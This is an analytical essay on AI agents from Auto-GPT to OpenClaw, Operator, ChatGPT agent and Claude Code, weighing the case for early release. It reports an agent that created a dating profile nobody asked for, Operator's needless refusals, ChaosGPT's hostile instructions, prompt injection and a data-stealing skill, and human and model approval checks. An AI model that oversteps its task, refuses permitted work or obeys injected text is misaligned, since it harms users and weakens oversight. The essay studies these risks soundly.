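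A well-funded startup had not solved the problem either. Adept had raised $415 million and had its own model for operating software, so it did not depend on OpenAI's release decisions, but in April 2023 it was still trying to create a commercial assistant. This is weaker evidence, because Adept's model may have been worse than GPT-4.

A better rival explanation is that the scaffolds were bad. Voyager, another 2023 agent, played Minecraft much better than Auto-GPT did, and its developers showed that several parts of its scaffold contributed to the result. So some of Auto-GPT's failures came from its scaffold. But Voyager received a written description of the game and acted through code designed for the purpose, and the web is much less orderly. Better scaffolds could get more out of GPT-4 in a narrow setting, but they did not produce a reliable general assistant.

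OpenAI's release policy therefore explains little of the gap between chatbots and useful agents. The gap existed mainly because the models were not good enough, and nobody chose how long it would last. This weakens the case for crediting the early release of chatbots with giving the world time to adapt.

The same unreliability limited the harm Auto-GPT could do. One person instructed a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about people. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large bill from OpenAI. He added that such systems might later be hard to control.

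### The overhang argument and the reply to it

The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center was testing what GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could do as agents and had to decide how much to publish. Critics feared that publishing would help people build better agents. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded the center, argued in the summer of 2023 that speeding up agents built on language models was roughly neutral for safety and perhaps good, for two reasons.

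His first reason was the capability overhang. Companies were spending billions on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. If that continued, a small investment in agents could suddenly make AI much more capable. He called the unused ability "dry tinder". Work on agents in 2023, he argued, would use up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later, when the models were more dangerous.

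He put rough numbers on this. Suppose that work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, but slows it by *c* days later because the easy improvements have gone. Suppose also that a day of preparation later is worth *v* times as much as a day now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention. The net benefit, in present days, is then

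*cv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5 and that *v* was about 2 for technical safety work, in which case the two effects cancel. He thought *v* could be much higher for policy, which would make the trade favourable. But he was sympathetic to values of *c* anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and at 0 a day of work is lost. He said he would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately for the sake of safety.

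Christiano's second reason was that people can read what such an agent is doing. Auto-GPT pursues its goal by steps that a human would rate as sensible, and it writes them down. If good scaffolding can make up for a weaker model, people can reach a given level of ability with less optimization inside the model, where they cannot inspect it. Christiano thought this made a model less likely to learn to deceive its trainers.

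Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, saying that splitting a task into readable pieces hardly improved results on anything ("Auto-GPT does not actually work"). He expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a whole task and lets it work out how to do it. He thought this was among the worst ways to build AI if you want it to be easy to align. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably improve agents' performance only marginally. He also expected models trained this way to still reason in steps that at least looked comprehensible, and to use tools through the same interfaces as people.

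Habryka was right about the training. The model behind Operator, the browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025, combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Christiano's description of the result has also held up so far, since Operator used the same buttons and menus as people, and reasoning models write out long chains of steps. But his safety argument relied on the model choosing each step because a human would approve of it. A model rewarded for finishing tasks learns whichever steps have led to the reward, and its written reasoning may be readable without being the real explanation. Habryka later pointed to strange passages in the reasoning of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Another commenter replied that models were still poor at long chains of reasoning unless they wrote them out, which gives some hope that the text will remain informative.

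The overhang argument is harder to judge. Thousands of people tried to build a working agent with GPT-4 and few succeeded, so the model probably had little unused capability that ordinary scaffolding could have brought out. But the argument still counts against wishing the chat-only stage had lasted longer. If models had kept improving while nobody built agents, the first good scaffold would have been used with a much more capable model. OpenClaw seems to be an example of this.

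### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that this name was too close to its trademark Claude, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects to a model the user chooses, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek. The user messages it through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app, and it can manage email, use a web browser and keep a calendar. Users can extend what it does with "skills", which are folders of written instructions that anyone can share. Fortune (2026) described OpenClaw as "always on", whereas ChatGPT in 2023 responded only when prompted.

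On 2 March 2026, fourteen weeks after its first release, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub. Auto-GPT had about 185,000 after more than three years. Stars measure curiosity better than use, but small businesses and freelancers did use OpenClaw to look up potential customers and audit websites, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it.

Part of the attention came from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post and people are only supposed to watch. In April 2023, Latent Space had predicted social networks for AI. Many of the posts on Moltbook were manifestos or discussed consciousness, but journalists found that humans had got onto the site too, so the posts are poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. More seriously, 404 Media reported in early February that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

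Other problems came from OpenClaw's design. It needs access to email, calendars and messages to be useful, so a badly configured copy can expose all of them. It is also open to prompt injection through anything it reads. Cisco's security researchers found that one third-party skill they tested sent the user's data elsewhere without the user noticing. They faulted the skill library for not vetting uploads. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned people who could not use a command line that it was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

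An agent can overstep without being attacked. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore its capabilities and join platforms made for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on a dating site and was screening possible matches. He hadn't asked for this, and he said the profile didn't represent him authentically. The mistake resembles the unwanted plane ticket in OpenAI's white paper, but that example was hypothetical.

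The large companies mostly tried to get involved with OpenClaw. Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a nonprofit foundation would look after the project. That month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw's security risk to that of a virus, but by May Microsoft was internally testing a desktop product based on OpenClaw. The Chinese government was stricter, and in March it restricted the use of OpenClaw at banks, state agencies and state-owned companies, while several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it.

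### What three years had changed

Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that OpenClaw only feels new, which is right about its basic design. Auto-GPT already ran a model in a loop with tools and memory, and it was also the work of a single enthusiastic programmer. The largest change was in the models, which could now keep to a task well enough for people to trust them with their inboxes. Scaffolds had improved too, and the two causes are hard to separate. Running Auto-GPT's original code on a 2026 model would be a good test of how much the better models contributed.

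As a result, the typical failure changed from an agent downloading an article again, which cost a user in 2023 a few dollars, to more serious mistakes. In 2026 the agent might do the job competently for the wrong person, or do a job that nobody had given it. Under the argument for early release, people should have spent the chatbot years preparing for these higher stakes.

The agent's default safeguards had not kept up. Auto-GPT showed the user its reasoning and proposed next step and asked for approval before every action. New Atlas warned that users who switched this off did so at their own risk, and Latent Space said the fully automatic mode was very likely to go wrong and needed close watching. But approving every action was tedious, and people want OpenClaw because it keeps working when they are not looking.

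Developers had also lost some of their ability to intervene. Almost all agents in April 2023 depended on OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could in principle have cut them off. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that agents might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4. By 2026 OpenClaw users could switch to DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, so a company that refused to serve them would mainly have sent them to other models.

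Prompt injection was already a known problem in April 2023, when Latent Space listed it among those that agent builders had to solve. OpenClaw was still vulnerable to it almost three years later. In August 2026 the project released version 2.0, which was easier to install and meant for a wider public. The Register found that it stored passwords unencrypted and that users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

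## Computer-using agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

Auto-GPT acted through a short list of commands, and ChatGPT's plugins let it work only with companies that had written a plugin. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave developers a model that could operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first frontier model to offer this skill in public beta. OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies defended these releases with versions of OpenAI's 2023 argument for releasing chatbots.

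### Operating a computer from screenshots

The scaffold sends the model a screenshot and the user's instructions. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at a given point or typing some text. The scaffold performs the action, takes a new screenshot, and repeats the process. In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic explained that Claude aims a click by counting how many pixels the cursor has to move across and down. Training it to count accurately was critical because language models are bad at such counting, just as they often miscount the letters in a word.

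Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer with only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Claude could also correct itself and try again when it hit an obstacle.

Claude was still clumsy at using a computer. It had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and because it saw the screen as a series of still pictures, it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between them. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another demonstration, it left a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

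OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on real computers, gives a rough measure of how well AI systems can use a computer. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, or 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%, and people generally score between 70% and 75%. Even so, Anthropic reported that companies such as DoorDash and Replit were already trying Claude on tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps.

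A typical plugin was fairly safe because it could take only a few actions, but a model that works from the screen can press any button its user could press. Anthropic presented this range as the main attraction, since developers no longer had to build special tools for the model.

### Anthropic's case for an early release

Anthropic kept the new model at ASL-2, like all its earlier models. It argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so the danger depends on those skills. Anthropic expected future models to pose catastrophic risks that would require ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and thought computer use might make those risks worse. It therefore thought it was probably better to introduce computer use while models needed only ASL-2 safeguards, and to start working on any safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

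This is the argument OpenAI made in February 2023, applied to weak agents instead of chatbots. The stakes were low in 2023 because ChatGPT only wrote text. Claude could operate a computer by October 2024, but the stakes were still supposed to be low because it was not very capable.

Weak agents probably prepare developers for strong agents better than chatbots do. An agent that struggles to scroll can still read a malicious web page and follow its instructions, so its developer will encounter prompt injection in roughly the form it will take in stronger agents. Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern at launch for this reason.

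But Anthropic's reasoning counts against the view that the chatbot years were good preparation. If developers had already learned most of what they needed from chatbots, they would have had less reason to release a weak agent early to learn from it. Anthropic particularly wanted to avoid adding computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous model. This concern resembles Christiano's overhang argument, and a long chat-only stage would lead to the situation Anthropic feared.

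The argument also assumes that public release teaches a developer things that private testing can't. *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer*, from Sherwood News, noted that Anthropic was releasing the tool before it fully understood how people could misuse it. Anthropic compared releasing the tool then with adding the skill to a riskier model later. It could also have started with a small group of invited testers. That would have avoided an overhang and exposed fewer people, but Anthropic would have found fewer problems.

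Using ASL grades to decide whether the stakes are low has another problem. The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing a model or using it to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They have little to do with more ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or sending a private document to a stranger, yet Anthropic said its chief concerns about computer use were present-day harms of this kind. So although an ASL-2 grade was good evidence that Claude would not contribute to a catastrophe, it did little to show that Claude could safely be given access to someone's email.

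### How long the stakes stayed low

By Anthropic's own classification, the low-stakes period lasted 212 days. It ended on 22 May 2025, when the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It had not applied them to any earlier model.

That figure may be too low, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and that it wanted to develop and test them before they became necessary. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic also released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, so developers could still build agents on an ASL-2 model. But Anthropic's case for releasing computer use early had depended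 on its best model belonging in ASL-2, and after May 2025 the company could no longer say with confidence that it did.

OSWorld scores suggest a longer period. In *Computer-Using Agent*, OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% for the model behind Operator, which it released in January 2025. In October 2025 the startup AGI, Inc. claimed 76.26% for its own agent in *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), and in December Simular (2025) claimed 72.6% for its own, just above the human score of 72.36%. General-purpose models from the large developers reached the human range a little later. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, on its release in February 2026, as heise online reported in *GPT-5.4*. OpenAI announced a score of 75.0% the following month in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2.

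The low-stakes period therefore lasted about seven months by Anthropic's grades and twelve to sixteen months by OSWorld. Either is enough time for a developer to train better classifiers, but hardly enough for a legislature to act.

A higher score also changes how people use an agent. Few people would leave an agent alone with their inbox if it failed at 85% of its tasks, but they might if it failed at 25%, which is still one task in four. OSWorld measures how many tasks an agent completes, not how much damage its failures do, so an agent can reach the human score without being as safe as a human assistant.

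### Zaremba's criticism

OpenAI was working on its own agent when Anthropic released computer use. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) relayed reports that worries about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's agent. According to Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, an OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent is exposed to more attacks than a chatbot while browsing and can do far more damage once an attacker controls it.

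Some people at OpenAI were reportedly surprised by what they called Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, publicly criticized Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards. According to The Decoder, he said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. Tech Edition quoted a milder version from his post on X, in which he wrote that he could "only imagine the negative reactions".

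Zaremba was not neutral, since OpenAI lists him among the leaders of the Operator project. Anthropic did release its agent with some safeguards, including classifiers to detect when someone was using the skill and whether harm was occurring. With an American election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. But Anthropic left much of the protection against prompt injection to its customers, telling developers to take precautions, such as isolating Claude from sensitive data, and to begin with low-risk tasks.

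His criticism therefore has some merit, although Anthropic was selling a component to programmers, who could add their own approval steps, while Operator was a finished product for subscribers. When OpenAI released Operator's model to selected developers on 11 March 2025, 140 days after Anthropic's launch, it advised them, as Anthropic had, to keep the model in an isolated environment and have a person supervise it. But OpenAI also carried over some of Operator's automatic checks.

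The delay shows that a developer can hold back an agent over a known safety problem, even while a rival is selling one. Operator came out 93 days after Claude's computer use. By then OpenAI had built several new defences, but it acknowledged that it had not solved prompt injection. If Zaremba was right about the likely reaction, fear of bad publicity may have helped keep Operator in testing, though it evidently did not have the same effect on Anthropic.

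### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI wrote that Operator turned AI "from a passive tool to an active participant" in the digital ecosystem. Operator needed an input to start, but then it carried on by itself. Less than two years earlier, Altman had reassured ABC News that ChatGPT waits for someone to give it an input.

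OpenAI called the Operator launch a "safe and iterative rollout" and planned to learn from a small audience before admitting more people. It told Axios that it was releasing the agent slowly for safety (*OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you*, 2025). OpenAI could limit who bought Operator but not which accounts they logged it into, and Axios pointed out that companies' IT departments might not be ready for employees who brought agents to work.

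Suppose a user asks Operator to order groceries. It opens the shop's website in a remote browser that the user can watch and take over at any time. When the site requires a password or card number, Operator asks the user to type it in, and OpenAI does not record the screen while the user is in control. Operator fills the basket and should ask for approval before placing the order. If the task moves to a more sensitive site, such as an email service, watch mode pauses Operator whenever the user stops paying attention or leaves the page. A separate monitor model checks the screen for suspicious content and can also pause the task. If the user also asks for a bank transfer, Operator should decline.

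OpenAI decided which of Operator's actions needed the user's approval by considering how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator may buy shoes once the user agrees, since buying the wrong pair is only a nuisance, but OpenAI told it to refuse to trade shares because that is riskier.

The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator made 13 errors when OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind users might request. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having Operator ask the user for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

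These safeguards depended on the model behaving as trained. In a test of 607 tasks that called for confirmation, Operator asked for it 92% of the time on average. It refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to decline, but it also refused many requests it should have accepted. On a standard test of needless refusals, where a higher score is better, it scored 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

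OpenAI had proposed several of these measures in its 2023 white paper on agents, so it had used some of the intervening time to turn its own suggestions into working features. This supports the adaptation argument, at least as it applies to the developer.

OpenAI rated Operator's risk as Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories it tracked: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards.

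Operator received its Low ratings partly because it had trouble reading text on the screen. In one biology test, it found the right page of a public genetic database in all ten attempts, but never copied out 60 letters of the sequence correctly. It passed only 1% of the biology tasks overall. In the autonomy tests, it tended to read passwords and other random-looking strings off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it misread them. OpenAI was right to rate the model it had tested as low-risk, but a developer could remove this limitation by letting an agent handle text directly.

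### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI did so on 17 July 2025, less than six months later. ChatGPT agent combined Operator with deep research, a feature that searches the web and writes long reports. It had a visual browser like Operator's, a text browser, a terminal for running commands and connections to apps such as Gmail. OpenAI described the launch as the first time users could ask ChatGPT to act on the web, which is true only if plugins are excluded.

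OpenAI combined Operator with deep research partly because it had learned from deploying Operator that many users were asking for work better suited to deep research. That lesson was about the product rather than safety.

OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's, even with stronger safeguards, because it had more tools and would reach more people. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus and Team plans got access within days, but people in Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait.

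The agent kept Operator's takeover and watch modes and still had to ask for confirmation before consequential actions. It did so in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about the same as Operator, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI thought its test understated the true rate, and the agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction. It refused 89% of risky financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for a later version. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker could not trick it into revealing what it remembered about a user.

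The largest change was in biology and chemistry, where OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It added safeguards, including always-on classifiers and further training to refuse dangerous requests.

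The two ratings are not exactly comparable. Operator's came from a scorecard that OpenAI used to decide whether it could release a model, whereas the later rating described what the model might be able to do and determined which safeguards it needed. But OpenAI had found Operator's biological risk to be low even before adding safeguards, and 175 days later it could not rule out a high risk from the later model. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its best model 212 days after releasing a weak agent. Both companies had released agents when the risk of catastrophe seemed low, and by the summer neither was still confident that it was.

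Fewer people used the new agent than OpenAI had hoped. A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that it had about four million weekly paying users around its launch, but fewer than one million within a few months. OpenAI had wanted it to reach 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 680 million weekly users. According to the same person, people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. As with plugins in 2023, low use limited both the damage the agent could do and how much could be learned from it.

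### The limits of March 2023

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had relaxed most of the limits it set when it announced plugins. The table lists the first clear departure from each limit in OpenAI's general-purpose agents and the models behind them.

| Limit in March 2023 | Date relaxed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms | 23 January 2025 | Operator could fill in forms and place orders |
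| The browser handled only text | 23 January 2025 | Operator worked from screenshots |
| The browser retrieved pages through Bing, with its content filter | 23 January 2025 | Operator opened websites in its own browser, and OpenAI blocked some of them |
| ChatGPT could act only through plugins that the user had switched on | 23 January 2025 | Operator could use ordinary websites without a plugin |
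| OpenAI admitted a small group from a waitlist | 23 January 2025, then 17 July 2025 | Operator was open to all American Pro subscribers, and ChatGPT agent to Plus and Team subscribers as well |
| The browser and code tool ran in OpenAI's isolated systems | 11 March 2025 | Selected developers could let Operator's model control other computers |
| Code had no internet access | 17 July 2025, in part | ChatGPT agent's terminal could download images and certain datasets |
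| Plugin developers had to ask users to confirm before sending data to a service | March 2026, in part | OpenAI let developers set their own confirmation policies for GPT-5.4 |

Most of the changes came at once, with Operator, 22 months after the limits took effect. OpenAI was not necessarily careless in making them. It had called the ban on internet access for code an "initial" tradeoff, and it introduced new protections as it removed old ones. It also had to remove some of the limits to sell an agent at all, because an agent whose browser cannot submit forms cannot buy groceries.

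But OpenAI had replaced some fixed barriers with trained behavior that the model usually followed. In 2023 the browser could not submit a form, however badly the model behaved. Operator could submit forms and was trained to ask first, which it did about nine times out of ten.

OpenAI kept its restriction on internet access for code longer than its other technical limits, and loosened it rather than removing it. ChatGPT agent's terminal could send only GET requests, the same rule OpenAI had applied to its browser in 2023. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit this restriction, watch mode and the ban on memory.

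OpenAI has since brought back at least one old limit as an option. In June 2026 it offered a Lockdown Mode for sensitive work that turned off live browsing to prevent data theft, according to the newsletter Newsroom Test in *OpenAI adds a security kill switch, signals ChatGPT is becoming something bigger* (2026). Customers who chose it lost much of what made the product useful.

### Altman's launch warning

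On the day ChatGPT agent came out, Altman wrote that he would describe it to his own family as experimental and not yet something for "high-stakes uses" or for a lot of personal information. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025) quotes him as saying that, "in the spirit of iterative deployment", OpenAI would warn users heavily and leave them free to take actions carefully if they wished.

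Altman gave the example of a user who tells the agent to deal with everything in an email inbox without further questions. A malicious message could then trick the agent into giving away private information. He expected attackers to try this in ways OpenAI could not predict, and recommended giving agents only the access they need for each task. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes him as writing that society, the technology and the strategy for reducing risk would "need to co-evolve".

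OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published before ChatGPT could take actions, described the stakes as relatively low. By July 2025, they were low only if users followed Sam Altman's advice and kept important matters away from OpenAI's agent.

There is a good case for launching anyway. OpenAI can't find every attack in a laboratory. When outside experts tested Operator, OpenAI told them to avoid causing real harm and acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases. Nobody had a complete defence against prompt injection, so a company that waited for one might have waited indefinitely. The people who used ChatGPT agent had chosen to pay for it and could read the warning, which was unusually frank for a product launch.

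The Decoder replied that users, not OpenAI, would bear the responsibility if something went wrong. It accepted that learning from real use might be necessary, but thought that with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users there would almost certainly be victims. Only paying subscribers had access, so fewer people were at risk, but the number was still large. As a rough illustration, if four million people each gave the agent one task a week, it made mistakes at the same rate as Operator in OpenAI's test, and confirmations caught nine out of ten, about 50,000 mistakes a week would remain. Some 20,000 of them would be hard to reverse or possibly severe. Most would be closer in severity to a wrong food order than to a stolen bank account.

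A warning is most useful when people can act on it. Users can decide not to connect a bank account, but they can't judge the chance of an attack that OpenAI itself was unable to predict. The advice to give the agent as little access as possible also conflicts with the agent's purpose. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested connecting Gmail and asking the agent to summarize the inbox. PC Gamer recalled that Meredith Whittaker, the head of the messaging app Signal, had warned earlier that year that agents threaten the security of everything they connect because they need access to so much of a person's data.

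Other people's information is at risk too. An inbox contains messages from friends, patients or clients who never saw Altman's post and did not agree to the experiment. A person who receives a mistaken email cannot opt out either.

Altman's approach does fit part of the original argument. OpenAI released an imperfect system, told people that it was imperfect and planned to improve it with what it learned. But mistakes were also supposed to do little harm while everyone was learning, and OpenAI's safeguards could only partly ensure that. The rest depended on users' own caution. When something went wrong, users suffered much of the harm, while OpenAI gained most of the knowledge. A developer could partly correct this imbalance by compensating users for losses that its agent causes.

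The warnings persisted, which makes the bargain look worse. In December 2025 a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) still doubted that the tradeoff made sense for everyday users and expected prompt injection to remain a problem for a long time. Anthropic had tested a version of Claude for the Chrome browser in which about one in nine attempted injections succeeded even with its defences on, a rate that Willison called catastrophic. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* was more relaxed, and said that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology".

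In March 2026 Anthropic let Claude control users' own computers through its coding tool. *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026) reports that the company advised users to start with apps they trusted and to avoid sensitive data. Anthropic had given developers much the same advice in October 2024, when Claude could complete about one in seven tasks on the OSWorld benchmark.

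## Claude Code and the decline of step-by-step approval

Anthropic's advice about trusted apps, like Altman's warning about ChatGPT agent, left users to supervise their agents. Programmers are the best test of whether people learn to do this, because they took up agents early and use them heavily. Anthropic says people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

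### What Claude Code asks before it acts

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. It works on the user's own machine. If a programmer asks it to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax, Claude searches the project's files, reads those that look relevant, changes a few lines and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it tries again. Much of this happens through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These commands can run tests, but they can also delete a folder or send a password to a stranger.

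In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude can read the project's files freely, but Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces this rule whatever the model tries to do. This makes the rule firmer than Operator's confirmations, which depended on a model trained to ask.

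Users can remove the questions one at a time, by choosing "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that allows a certain type of command. They can also switch to another mode. Anthropic described these in late 2026:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files inside the project folder |
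| Plan | Explore and write a plan, but edit nothing until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most things, after a second model has reviewed the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

Anthropic named one of the flags that turn on bypass mode `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

Auto mode came out on 24 March 2026, according to The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026). It began as a research preview for Team customers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Until then, approving each action had been the normal way to use Claude Code for nearly eighteen months. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan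 for people working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, with a few exceptions.

### How experienced users behave

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, drew on millions of interactions with Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

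The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversee Claude, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Beginners, it said, rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step. It advised against laws requiring people to approve every action, because it thought such laws would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from longer unattended runs, but it published enough detail for others to check its argument.

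The data fit that account but don't prove it. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledged. And users in Manual mode can refuse a command they dislike, while users with automatic approval have to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. On a related measure, Anthropic's own staff instead intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

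Why users interrupt Claude matters more than how often they do. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and in the largest group, 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The common reasons listed did not include stopping Claude from doing something dangerous.

### Approval fatigue

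OpenAI warned in a 2023 white paper on agents that users might approve requests without really reviewing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and a careful person would accept them too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though people expect to revise plans.

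Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those it missed. In this setting, adding human review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

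Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a change to its product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what anyone had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, and another left the decisions to a model. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The people who set rules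 blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. The model blocked 14.5 percentage points more than they did, and the people who reviewed each action blocked 20 points more, so human approval did at least as well as automated review.

The two results are compatible. Yan's participants faced 18 requests, more than a third of them bad. A programmer may see hundreds of requests in a day, nearly all harmless and all written in code. Staying alert is much easier under Yan's conditions. Even so, Yan found that people liked to keep decisions for themselves but didn't use them to refuse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

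Reading an approval prompt does not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Reports of damage leave out the times approval worked, so they cannot show how often it fails.

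Programmers describe the same decline. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that asking for approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents as they worked, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

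*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve. Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

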